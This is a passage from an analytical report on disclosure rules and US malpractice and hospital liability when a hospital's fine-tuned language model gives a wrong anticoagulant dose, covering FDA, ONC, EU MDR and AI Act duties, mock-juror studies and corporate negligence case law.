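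How much a disclosure helps also depends on who reads it. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is asking whether tools for generalists carry different risks from tools for specialists. Without a warning, a junior doctor on a surgical ward might miss a wrong anticoagulant dose that a blood specialist could catch.

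### Health record software

One binding US disclosure rule is about to end. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for electronic health record software. Developers join voluntarily, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes.

Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post, lists what they cover, including the tool's developer and funder, intended patients, known risks, training data, validation and performance. All of these describe the tool in general, so a doctor could learn how often it was wrong but not whether a particular answer was doubtful.

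The duty covers tools that a developer supplies as part of its certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains. It could therefore apply to an assistant that a hospital buys from its health record supplier, but it did not require the hospital in the anticoagulant case to disclose anything about the assistant it had built itself.

ONC's final HTI-5 rule removes the model card requirement, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the health IT certification programme's 60 criteria, but the final rule removes 14 and revises seven, Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. Most of the changes take effect on 27 December 2026 and the rest on 1 January 2027 (ONC, *Health Data, Technology,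 and Interoperability*, 2026).

The decision support criterion remains in a narrower form. It probably still covers conventional tools based on published evidence. For these tools, ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) requires details such as the source of the recommendation and the tool's developer. A language model that generates a dose from its weights has no such source to cite.

ONC argues that lighter rules will give developers more time to meet hospitals' needs and make it easier for new companies to enter the market. A large hospital can still require the same information before it buys, but a small one has less bargaining power.

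### Instructions for use under EU device law

In the EU, Annex I of the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) requires a medical device's instructions for use to state its intended users and patients, its performance characteristics, its remaining risks and any limits on its use. If the device has a measuring function, the instructions must also state the accuracy the manufacturer claims for it. Recommending a dose is probably not measuring, so this requirement may not apply to the anticoagulant assistant. For most Class III devices, the manufacturer must also write a summary of safety and clinical performance for the public.

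A hospital that uses the in-house exemption must still meet the relevant parts of Annex I, and those on instructions seem to apply to a tool that thousands of staff may use. The hospital in the anticoagulant case should therefore have told its doctors in writing how well the assistant performed on dosing questions and where it was unreliable. If it had never tested the assistant on patients with poor kidney function, it should have told them that too.

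Annex I requires a manufacturer to first reduce risks through safe design as far as possible, then add protective measures such as alarms where appropriate, and finally inform users of the risks that remain. For a dosing assistant, safe design might mean taking the dose from the drug label instead of the model's text. An alert when repeated answers disagree would be a protective measure. An instruction telling doctors to check kidney function comes last, and would not excuse the hospital from considering the first two steps.

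The MDR does not mention confidence levels, but a manufacturer might still have to disclose them if its risk analysis for the product showed that this was the best way to control a particular risk.

### Articles 13 to 15 of the AI Act

For high-risk systems, the AI Act is more specific. Under Article 13, the provider must give the deployer instructions that include:

- the accuracy the provider found in testing, and the circumstances that may reduce it
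- known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks to health
- performance for particular groups of people, where appropriate
- information that helps the deployer interpret the output, where applicable

Article 15 requires the system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must state in the instructions what that level is and how it was measured. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard that output when necessary and stay aware of automation bias.

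One could argue from Articles 13 and 14 that every answer should come with a confidence level. A language model writes right and wrong answers in the same confident style, so a doctor who sees only the text cannot tell how far to trust it. If the software produces a reliable measure of uncertainty but does not show it, the provider has arguably failed to make the output interpretable.

The better reading is that a provider must consider how users will recognise doubtful answers, but may choose a method other than a confidence score, such as programming the system to withhold answers below a tested threshold. Article 15 requires the provider to declare the accuracy of the system, not the reliability of each output. The duty to supply information for interpreting outputs applies only "where applicable", and the oversight measures in Article 14 have to be appropriate and proportionate. Legislators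 could easily have required a score beside every answer if they had wanted one. Requiring scores could also mislead users, since experiments suggest that a high confidence score can make a wrong answer more persuasive.

These articles start to apply to AI medical devices in August 2028, but they will probably not cover exempt in-house devices even then. A hospital outside the exemption would be both provider and deployer, so it would have to write the instructions that a provider normally gives a deployer.

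Article 53 requires the technology company to inform those who build on its model, unless the open-source exemption removes this duty. The duty also concerns the model in general and does not require a confidence level for each answer.

### Draft European standards

Harmonised standards are supposed to spell out these general duties in technical detail. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been drafting them at the European Commission's request. One draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and another, prEN 18229-2, covers accuracy and robustness. Together, the two drafts correspond roughly to Articles 12 to 15.

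A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. The presumption starts only when the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Providers may use another method if they can show that it meets the law. A recommendation in the final accuracy standard to display a confidence level for each answer would therefore not create a legal duty to do so, but it could still influence what notified bodies and courts regard as good practice.

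### The rules compared

| Rule | General performance | Doubt about one answer | Who informs whom | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA decision support guidance, 2026 | Validation results and untested groups | Missing or unexpected patient data | Software developer informs clinicians | No, but software must meet the statutory criterion to be exempt |
| FDA draft on AI devices, 2025 | Accuracy, results by group, model card | No warning on each answer, but studies of how outputs vary | Manufacturer informs the FDA and users | No |
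| FDA discussion paper, 2026 | Results in up to ten test areas | Tests whether the device shows doubt or defers | Manufacturer informs the FDA | No |
| US health IT certification, until HTI-5 takes effect | 31 source attributes | No | Health record developer informs users | Yes, for certified software |
| US health IT certification, afterwards | No model card for predictive tools | No | Nobody | No duty remains |
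| MDR, Annex I | Performance, remaining risks, limits on use | Not expressly | Manufacturer informs users, probably including in-house users | Yes |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Accuracy, known risks, results by group where appropriate | Help with interpreting outputs, but no set figure | Provider informs deployer | From August 2028 for AI medical devices |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Limitations of the system | Overseers must be able to interpret and reject outputs | Provider equips the people who oversee the system | From August 2028 for AI medical devices |
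| AI Act, Article 53 | Capabilities and limitations of the model | No | Model developer informs companies that build on it | Yes, unless the open-source exemption applies |

### What a hospital receives with the weights

OpenBioLLM-70B, which Testoni and Calixto found badly calibrated on questions about procedures, is a realistic example of a medical model that a hospital can download. The company Saama fine-tuned it from Meta's Llama 3 and published it in 2024, so its history resembles that of the model in the anticoagulant case.

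In the model card, Saama reports an average score of about 86% on nine sets of biomedical questions, with scores ranging from about 94% on professional medicine to 74% on Indian medical entrance exams. The card has no calibration results, so a hospital can't tell from it how confident the model is when it is wrong. It also has no error rates for different groups of patients and no test of whether the model adjusts doses for kidney function.

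Saama strongly advises against using OpenBioLLM for patient care or clinical decision support, because nobody has rigorously evaluated it in real healthcare settings. In its model card for Llama 3, Meta more generally tells developers to test the safety of their own application before they deploy it. A hospital that downloads OpenBioLLM for its doctors would be ignoring Saama's advice and would need to take Meta's seriously.

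One tip in Saama's model card could hide the model's uncertainty. Saama suggests setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero if the answers are too long. The model then normally gives the same answer every time, so a hospital that repeated each question to measure uncertainty would see almost perfect agreement, even where uncertainty was high. The hospital would have to repeat the questions at a higher temperature or read the token probabilities instead.

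The card describes only the model that Saama released. The hospital can test the finished assistant and write its own card, with results for dosing questions and for patients with poor kidney function. If it doesn't, its doctors are unlikely to see even Saama's warning, which is on the download page, not in the interface where they type their questions.

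## When is the clinician liable under US malpractice law?

A doctor who never saw a warning about the model can still be liable for following its advice. The test in US malpractice law is what a competent doctor would have done for the same patient. A competent doctor checks kidney function before prescribing many anticoagulants, so the doctor in the anticoagulant case was probably negligent. No published US decision appears to involve a doctor who followed a language model's advice. The best guides to how such a claim would go are the general rules, a decision about older software and several experiments with mock jurors.

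### What the patient has to prove

State law governs most malpractice claims. The patient has to prove that:

- the doctor owed the patient a duty of care
- the doctor's conduct fell below the standard of care
- this failure caused the injury
- the patient suffered a loss that the law compensates

A doctor who treats a patient owes that patient a duty of care, and a serious bleed is plainly a loss. The dispute in the anticoagulant case would be about the standard of care and causation.

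Few jurors know how to dose an anticoagulant, so the patient normally needs another doctor to testify about what the standard of care required and how the defendant fell short of it. The rare exceptions include errors that anyone could recognise and errors that the doctor admits. Many states also require a supporting statement from an expert at the start of the lawsuit. In January 2026 the US Supreme Court held that Delaware's version of this requirement does not apply in federal court, according to *Supreme Court Rejects Affidavit of Merit Requirement* (2026), a note by the law firm Jackson Kelly. The ruling mainly helps patients who live in a different state from the doctor and the hospital, because they can often sue in federal court. They will still need an expert at trial.

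The patient usually has to show that the error more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose 4% of similar patients bleed on the reduced dose and 7% on the full dose. Of every seven bleeds on the full dose, four would have happened anyway, so the probability that the error caused the patient's bleed is 3/7, or 43%. On those figures alone, the claim fails. If the full dose raised the risk to 10%, the probability would be 60% and the claim could succeed. The full dose therefore has to more than double the risk, unless other evidence links the patient's bleed to the dose, such as a very high level of the drug in their blood.

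### Custom and reasonable care

In most negligence cases, following common practice is evidence of reasonable care but not proof of it, because a whole industry can be careless. For most of the twentieth century, legal scholars thought doctors were an exception: custom set the standard of care, so a doctor who followed it was not negligent. *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) gives two traditional reasons for this exception, which are that lay jurors should not condemn treatments most doctors use and that people trusted doctors to put patients before profit.

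In other states, the standard is what a reasonable doctor would have done, even if most doctors do something else. Peters found that about 40% of states used such language by 2000. In a later survey of standard jury instructions, the figure was above half. The reasonable-doctor and custom standards differ less in practice than on paper, because expert witnesses seldom know what share of doctors would have acted as the defendant did. Even in states that formally follow custom, judges therefore often let experts testify about what is acceptable.

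The best-known case rejecting custom as a defense is *Helling v. Carey*, which the Supreme Court of Washington decided in 1974. Eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, because only about one in 25,000 had it. A 32-year-old woman went blind, and the court held her doctor negligent despite the doctor's having followed that practice, a step few other courts have taken.

In May 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers, approved its first restatement of malpractice law. Restatements summarise and sometimes try to improve the law. They do not bind courts, but courts often follow them. The *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* defines reasonable care as the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent" among similar providers in similar circumstances. Peters, who advised the drafters, calls this a compromise. Under it, jurors cannot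 invent their own medical standards, but a common practice is no defence if doctors themselves consider it substandard.

Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025) lists the circumstances that count, including the patient's condition, the state of medical knowledge and the resources available where the doctor works. The restatement also lets a doctor use a practice guideline from an authoritative body as evidence of good care, but a patient cannot prove a breach merely by showing that the doctor departed from one. A language model's answer is not such a guideline. If the assistant had quoted a published guideline accurately, the doctor could have relied on the guideline itself.

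State courts will decide how much of the restatement to adopt. Aaron, Robertson and King (2025), in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, expect many courts to keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now. The US Supreme Court cited the restatement in a March 2026 case about Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors. The dissent cited the new definition, while the majority cited a different section, according to the ALI Adviser's *Chiles v. Salazar*. Because it was a free speech case, it did not test the definition in a malpractice claim.

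The two standards could lead to different results as hospitals adopt language models. If most doctors came to accept an assistant's doses without opening the patient's record, a court that followed custom might excuse a doctor who did the same. Under the restatement, the patient's expert could argue that the practice is common but not competent. Studies in which doctors adopted an AI's errors would not help the defence much under the restatement, because they show how doctors behave, not what their colleagues consider acceptable. The restatement is more favourable to an early user of a thoroughly tested tool, because the doctor would not have to show that most others were already using it.

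### The follow-or-reject grid

In 2019 the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen considered what might happen when an AI system recommends a treatment. The advice may match usual care or depart from it, it may be right or wrong for the patient, and the doctor may follow or reject it. In the simplest version, the doctor has only two treatments available, and the patient is harmed only if the doctor picks the wrong one.

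| Advice | Right for this patient? | Doctor's response | Harm? | Doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | Yes | Follows | No | No |
| Usual care | Yes | Rejects | Yes | Probably |
| Usual care | No | Follows | Yes | Probably not |
| Usual care | No | Rejects | No | No |
| Unusual care | Yes | Follows | No | No |
| Unusual care | Yes | Rejects | Yes | Probably not |
| Unusual care | No | Follows | Yes | Probably |
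| Unusual care | No | Rejects | No | No |

A doctor is liable only if they give unusual care and the patient is harmed, regardless of what the AI advised. A doctor who wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a reason to use AI only to confirm what they already planned to do, and to ignore any new suggestion, even a better one.

That could change as more doctors use these systems. If following a particular tool became accepted practice, a doctor who followed its unusual advice would have a defence, and one who rejected its good advice might no longer have one. The new defence for following the tool seems more likely to come soon, because the law usually tolerates more than one accepted school of thought, which also protects doctors who keep to the older practice.

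The doctor in the anticoagulant case is probably liable, having followed wrong advice to give unusual care that harmed the patient. The full dose is usual for most patients, but under the restatement the patient's condition is one of the relevant circumstances, and courts that follow custom also ask what doctors do for patients like this one. For a patient with poor kidney function, a full dose is unusual care when the drug's label calls for less. If the full dose were usual care for this patient, the doctor would have followed wrong but conventional advice and would probably not be liable.

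The doctor's best defence would be to dispute that description. The doctor could argue that some competent doctors would have given the full dose because the patient's kidney function was close to the cut-off or the risk of a clot was high enough. Peters concludes from decades of research on verdicts that jurors who cannot choose between opposing experts tend to find for the doctor. This defence would be less convincing if the doctor had never looked at the kidney results, because the doctor would be defending a judgement that nobody had made.

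### What courts have decided

The grid assumes the doctor is choosing between two treatments. In practice, the patient's lawyer would probably focus on the doctor's failure to check the model's answer. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024), which reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, some of them outside healthcare, discusses a case on this point. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), doctors had used a heart screening program on a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects. The program classified the patient as "normal", the doctors accepted this, and the patient died weeks later. The court let the claim against the doctors go to trial on the allegation that they should have scrutinised the result or reached the right conclusion themselves.

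In *Sampson*, as in the anticoagulant case, the doctors could have noticed the problem without understanding the software. They had the family history, just as the doctor in the other case had the kidney results. But the ruling only allowed the claim to proceed and did not establish that the doctors were negligent. The program was also not a language model, although Mello and Guha found that courts do not appear to distinguish AI from ordinary software.

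Legal precedents on clinicians' liability for AI errors were still scarce in November 2026, when the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from that liability. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that experts know of few precedents in radiology, where doctors use AI extensively. Most malpractice claims settle out of court, and those that go to trial can take years, so researchers have studied mock jurors instead.

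### Jurors and the doctor who overrode the AI

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published the most detailed of these experiments in NEJM AI in May 2025. They recruited two groups of lay people, 652 and 682, and gave each group a written case in which a patient or family was suing a radiologist. In one case the radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and in the other a lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. An answer of "no" counted as siding with the plaintiff. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, a report from a radiology news site, gives the results for every version:

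| What jurors read | Sided with plaintiff, brain bleed | Sided with plaintiff, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

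In both cases, jurors sided with the plaintiff more often when the radiologist had overridden a correct AI. In the brain bleed case, support for the plaintiff was 17 percentage points higher than when the radiologist had used no AI. Telling jurors that half of the AI's flags were false alarms removed this increase. In the lung cancer case, telling jurors the error rates changed support by only six or seven points. With about 130 people reading each version, differences of that size could be due to chance.

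Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI is never wrong. He says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that jurors who learn about AI's mistakes are more sympathetic to a radiologist who disagrees with it.

In March 2026 the team published a second experiment in Nature Health, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The 282 participants considered the brain bleed case again, this time with an AI that correctly flagged the scan and a radiologist who still missed the bleed. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. That share was 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. A doctor using a dosing assistant could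 similarly work out the dose before asking the model, but that takes time, and doctors may be using the assistant to save time.

The differences between versions are more informative than the percentages. Participants read a short summary and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and have to agree on a verdict. Real jurors also favour doctors more. Peters cites studies in which patients won fewer than 30% of malpractice cases, and only about half of those that independent medical reviewers thought they should win. The 73% figure is therefore not an estimate of a patient's chance of winning against a radiologist who ignored an AI.

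### Jurors and the doctor who followed wrong advice

In the anticoagulant case, unlike most of these scenarios, the AI was wrong and the doctor agreed with it. The closest scenarios in the NEJM AI experiment are those in which both the radiologist and the AI missed the abnormality. The AI's agreement did not significantly help or hurt the radiologist unless jurors learned that the AI was rarely wrong when it called an image normal. When they did, support for the plaintiff in the brain bleed case fell from 50% to 34%. Jurors might be similarly sympathetic to a doctor who followed an assistant with a very good record, but they may find it easier to forgive misreading an image, as the radiologists did, than overlooking a laboratory result.

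An older experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), directly tested how people judge doctors who accept wrong advice. It surveyed about 2,000 US adults in March 2020 and analysed 1,356 responses. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. In all four versions, the treatment harmed her, so they match the four rows of the grid in which harm occurs. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

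Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023, with 1,202 US adults in the final analysis. Higher scores mean that participants thought the decision more reasonable:

| Doctor's decision | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 |
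| Followed wrong advice to give the unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Rejected correct advice to give the unusual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Rejected correct advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 |

Under legal doctrine, a doctor who follows wrong advice to give an unusual dose should be in a worse position than one who rejects correct advice and gives the standard dose. Participants rated the first doctor slightly higher in 2020, and in 2023 the difference was too small to matter. Following the AI therefore seems to offer some protection with jurors, even when its advice departs from usual care. These attitudes may not be stable, since the penalty for rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7 between the surveys.

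Tacconelli and colleagues also put the scenarios to 248 doctors at German university hospitals. The doctors rated following the unusual advice about as highly as following the standard advice. This may matter in the United States too, because doctors testify there as experts on what was reasonable.

These results are only limited reassurance for the doctor in the anticoagulant case. In 2020, Tobia and colleagues told participants that the AI system had all the relevant regulatory approvals, which the hospital's assistant lacked. The doctor in their scenario also had no obvious sign that the dose was wrong. Jurors who learned that the kidney results were in the record and that the drug's label called for a lower dose would probably be less forgiving.

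Other research suggests that jurors who blame anyone will blame the doctor first. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who reported in 2025 that people consistently considered physicians more liable than the AI's vendor, the health system that adopted it or regulators. The researchers thought this was because people see the human operator as in control.

### Whether a warning exposes the doctor

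Doctors might object that displaying the model's uncertainty creates evidence against them. Mello and Guha explain that AI performs differently for different groups of patients, which makes it hard to prove that a doctor should have known an output was unreliable for a particular patient. A warning beside the answer would supply that proof, and the hospital's log might preserve it. In the brain bleed study, jurors were harsher on radiologists who dismissed a correct flag, and they might react the same way to a doctor who dismissed a message such as "low confidence, check kidney function".

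But a doctor who gets no warning still has to check the kidney results. That duty comes from the drug and the patient's condition, and it would exist even if the hospital had no assistant. In *Sampson*, the software's output was reassuring, and the doctors still faced a trial. Hiding the model's uncertainty would therefore do little to protect the doctor in the anticoagulant case.

A warning could matter a great deal when a competent doctor would have no other reason to suspect a mistake. Suppose the model missed a rare drug interaction that few doctors know about. A doctor who had received no warning would have a good defence, but one who had been warned would have had a reason to look up the interaction or call a pharmacist, and would need to explain why they did neither.

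The objection also overlooks the injuries that warnings prevent. Suppose that, without warnings, 30 patients are injured and sue, and jurors find half of the doctors, 15, liable. With warnings, jurors find three-quarters of the doctors liable because they ignored an alert. If the warnings prevent ten injuries, 20 patients sue and 15 doctors are still liable. If the warnings prevent more than ten, fewer doctors are liable overall, although each one who ignored a warning is worse off. Nobody has measured whether warnings from a language model would prevent that many injuries. A system that attached them to most answers probably wouldn't, because doctors would stop reading them.

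None of these juror experiments tested a doctor who ignored a displayed warning. The NEJM AI experiment gave jurors the tool's overall error rates after the event. Those rates made the radiologist's decision look sensible, because a high rate of false alarms is a reason to reject a flag and a low rate of misses is a reason to accept a "normal" result. But a high error rate would probably count against a doctor who followed wrong advice. If the hospital had told its doctors that the assistant got 22.5% of doses wrong for patients with poor kidney function, as in the earlier example, the patient's expert could easily argue that no competent doctor would follow it without checking. If the hospital knew the figure but didn't share it, the doctor could fairly say that nobody had passed on the warning.

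A fixed disclaimer under every answer is unlikely to change the doctor's liability much, because any doctor should already know that the model can be wrong.

In the anticoagulant case, a confidence display might well have shown high confidence and no warning. The doctor could tell the jury that this reassured them, and some jurors would sympathise. But the display would measure the model's confidence rather than the patient's kidney function. The doctor would have a better defence if a note in the record showed that they had seen the kidney results and had a reason for giving the full dose, because another doctor could testify that the reasoning was sound.

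## When is the hospital itself liable under US law?

If the doctor in the anticoagulant case was a hospital employee, the hospital has to compensate the patient for the doctor's negligence. Whether or not the doctor was an employee, the patient can sue the hospital over how it chose, tested and supervised the assistant. The hospital made the last changes to the model, so it would find it hard to blame anyone else for failing to test the final version.

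### Liability for employees

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for harm that its employees negligently cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If the hospital employed the doctor, the patient would only have to prove the claim against the doctor to hold the hospital liable too. That claim is fairly strong because the kidney results were in the record.

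Many doctors in US hospitals are independent contractors or work for a separate practice. California and Texas bar most hospitals from employing doctors. A hospital may still be liable for a contractor if it led the patient to believe the doctor worked for it. This happens most often in emergency departments, where patients don't choose their doctor.

Vicarious liability also covers other staff, such as a pharmacist who approved the dose or an engineer who carelessly fine-tuned the model. It doesn't cover the model itself, because the law doesn't treat software as a person who can be negligent. The patient therefore has to identify a failure by someone on the staff or by the hospital as an organisation.

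### The hospital's own duties

Courts began to hold hospitals directly responsible for the quality of care after *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital*, a 1965 Illinois Supreme Court case. An 18-year-old broke his leg playing college football and lost it after a doctor put the cast on too tight. The court held that the jury could find the hospital itself negligent for not having enough trained nurses checking the patient's circulation or for not requiring a second doctor to review the case.

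In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), a woman who took anticoagulants suffered bleeding in the brain after a car accident. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania let her claim against the hospital proceed and listed four duties that a hospital owes its patients directly:

- to use reasonable care in maintaining safe and adequate facilities and equipment
- to select and retain competent doctors
- to oversee everyone who practises medicine within its walls
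- to adopt and enforce adequate rules and policies for patient care

Under *Thompson*, the patient must also show that the hospital knew or should have known of the problem, and that its negligence was a substantial factor in the harm. Many states recognise similar claims, known as corporate negligence, though the details vary.

The duties on equipment and policies fit the anticoagulant case best. The hospital could argue that it did not know the assistant ignored kidney results. The patient would reply that it should have known, because a simple test would have revealed the fault.

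### Professional guidance as evidence

In *Darling*, the jury could consider accreditation standards, state licensing rules and the hospital's own bylaws as evidence of what was reasonable, although none of them was conclusive. The closest equivalent for AI is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, guidance that the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) released in September 2025. The Joint Commission accredits hospitals, and CHAI brings together health systems and technology companies.

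The guidance recommends that hospitals put someone with technical expertise in charge of AI, keep the board informed, test tools locally, monitor them and train their users. It expressly covers the oversight of "internally developed" tools as well as purchased ones, but says it is not intended to direct how AI tools are developed. A hospital that fine-tunes a model is therefore advised to have someone oversee and test the result, but gets no advice on how to choose the training records or what error rate to accept.

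In 2026, CHAI followed this with more detailed playbooks, written with more than 100 healthcare organisations, and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, the playbooks cover eight areas, including risk assessment and managing a tool from adoption to retirement. The certification covers a hospital's procedures and does not validate individual tools, so it would help the hospital show that it had a sensible process, but not that its assistant was safe for dosing.

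A court could give this guidance considerable weight because an accreditor wrote it for hospitals like the defendant. The hospital could reply that the guidance is voluntary and, by its own description, initial and high-level. The hospital would have more trouble explaining a breach of its own rules. For example, if its AI policy required a pharmacist to test any tool that recommends doses and nobody did, the patient's lawyer would show the policy to the jury.

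### Testing on local patients

The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to find out whether a tool has been tested on the kinds of patients they serve, and to tune or test it on local data. Fine-tuning on local records does not replace testing, because it can teach the model the hospital's writing style and past prescribing habits, including bad ones, without measuring how often its answers are wrong. The hospital also has to keep the test records out of the training set, or the results will look better than they should.

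Whether a failure to test caused the bleed depends on how common the fault was. Suppose the model got 22.5% of doses wrong for patients with poor kidney function, as in the earlier example. Twenty test questions about such patients would have had a more than 99% chance of exposing at least one error. A pharmacist could write and check those questions in a day or so, so even a small hospital could hardly call the test unreasonable. If the fault was very rare, the hospital could argue that a reasonable test would have missed it.

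A developer's warning weakens the hospital's defense. A hospital that gave its doctors OpenBioLLM for treatment decisions, against the published advice of its developer, Saama, could not easily claim that it had no reason to expect problems.

### Versions, monitoring and training

In *Henley J. Ambrose v. Saint Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta, Inc* (2014), a patient sued a hospital after a microscope's powerful, software-controlled lamps burned his back during spinal surgery in 2010. He alleged that the hospital had provided unsafe equipment, failed to update the software and failed to warn the surgeon of the risk. The trial court dismissed the case because he had not filed a supporting statement from an expert. The Georgia Court of Appeals reinstated it, but did not decide whether the hospital was at fault.

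A plaintiff could make the same allegations against a hospital that kept using a model after its developer had published a correction. Nobody sends the hospital that correction, so it has to check the download page or assign someone to follow the developer's announcements. Installing the new weights immediately could also be careless, because the hospital would first have to repeat its fine-tuning and test the result. The reasonable response to a dangerous fault is probably to block the affected questions the same day and replace the model after testing.

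How closely the hospital should monitor the assistant depends on the risk. Mello and Guha suggest four factors: how likely errors are, how likely someone is to catch them, how much harm they could do, and how likely an injured patient is to win compensation. Anticoagulant dosing is risky on at least two of these factors, because a busy doctor may miss an error and the resulting bleed can kill. Drafting a routine letter carries much less risk. The same assistant may do both, so the hospital should sample its logs by type of question and not just at random. The Joint Commission and CHAI likewise recommend checking tools that influence clinical decisions more often than administrative ones, and treating an unsafe recommendation as a patient safety event.

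Under *Thompson*, a hospital is liable for what it should have known as well as what it knew, so failing to monitor the model's answers is a poor defence. Monitoring can still create evidence against the hospital. If a pharmacist samples 500 answers and finds ten unsafe doses, the hospital knows of the problem and has to act. Federal law offers some protection, since hospitals can report safety events in confidence to listed patient safety organisations, and patients generally cannot use those reports in court. This protection doesn't cover the original logs or the patient's record.

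The guidance also calls for documented training on each tool's limitations. For this assistant, the most useful training would have taught doctors to check doses for patients with poor kidney function against the label. But even after 20 hours of training, the doctors in the Pakistani trial did worse when ChatGPT's suggestions contained errors. A jury could reasonably ask why the hospital relied on its doctors' vigilance when it could have made the software display the drug label.

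### Showing or hiding uncertainty

A hospital that runs an open-weight model can read the model's token probabilities and decide what doctors see. No US case or professional guidance requires the hospital to display a confidence score for each answer. The guidance mentions assessing confidence in a tool's outputs as part of monitoring, but it doesn't cover what to display.

Not showing doctors the model's confidence score is probably not negligent in itself, because high scores can make them trust wrong answers. A hospital could defend that choice if it had considered the evidence and used the scores another way, such as to withhold doubtful answers. Its defence would be weaker if it had found that low scores predicted dosing errors and still let those answers through without a warning. Displaying a score can also be careless if the hospital has never checked its calibration, because doctors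 may rely on a "95%" that doesn't match how often the model is right.

Whether a hospital should disclose error rates for particular groups of patients is easier to judge. If the hospital knew that the assistant was unreliable for patients with poor kidney function, telling the doctors would have taken almost no effort, and there is no comparable evidence that such a warning backfires. Concealing that error rate would resemble the failure to warn the surgeon that Ambrose alleged.

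In federal court and most state courts, the patient cannot use a later safety improvement, such as a warning added after the bleed, to prove earlier negligence. The hospital therefore has little legal reason to delay the warning for fear that it would look like an admission.

### Care provider or software maker

The hospital both treated the patient and built the software, so a court could classify the claim as medical malpractice, ordinary negligence or product liability. The classification affects what the patient has to prove and how much they can recover.

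| | Malpractice | Ordinary negligence | Strict product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical allegation | The hospital wrongly judged the assistant fit for dosing | The hospital forgot to install a correction | The assistant was defective |
| What the patient must prove | Care below the professional standard | Lack of ordinary care | A defect, but no carelessness |
| Expert's statement at the start | Required in many states | Usually not required | Usually not required |
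| Malpractice damages cap | Applies where the state has one | Often does not apply | Often does not apply |

In *Ambrose*, the Georgia Court of Appeals asked whether the alleged mistake involved professional judgement. Administrative and routine tasks did not, and the court's examples of ordinary negligence included a nurse's failure to switch on an alarm that a doctor had ordered. Failing to install a correction to the model, or losing track of which version was running, would also fit the category of ordinary negligence. Deciding that the assistant was accurate enough to advise on anticoagulants looks more like medical judgement.

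Georgia's Supreme Court later limited ordinary negligence claims mainly to situations that call for no medical judgement, according to the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary. The case concerned how staff responded to data from medical equipment. Egregious conduct does not turn a malpractice claim into an ordinary negligence claim. A Georgia patient who sued over the doctor's response to the assistant would therefore probably need to bring a malpractice claim, whereas one who sued over neglected software might not.

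California courts are more likely to call both malpractice. In *Flores v. Presbyterian Intercommunity Hospital* (2016), a patient sued after a rail on her hospital bed collapsed. The California Supreme Court held that careless maintenance of equipment integral to treatment is professional negligence, so she had sued too late. California's damages cap uses the same definition. If a jury awarded the patient in the anticoagulant case $500,000 for medical bills and lost earnings and $2 million for pain and suffering, the 2026 cap for a non-fatal injury would limit the second amount to $470,000 against the hospital. The patient could then recover $970,000 from the hospital instead of $2.5 million. The label doesn't affect damages this way in Georgia, because the Georgia Supreme Court struck down the state's cap in 2010.

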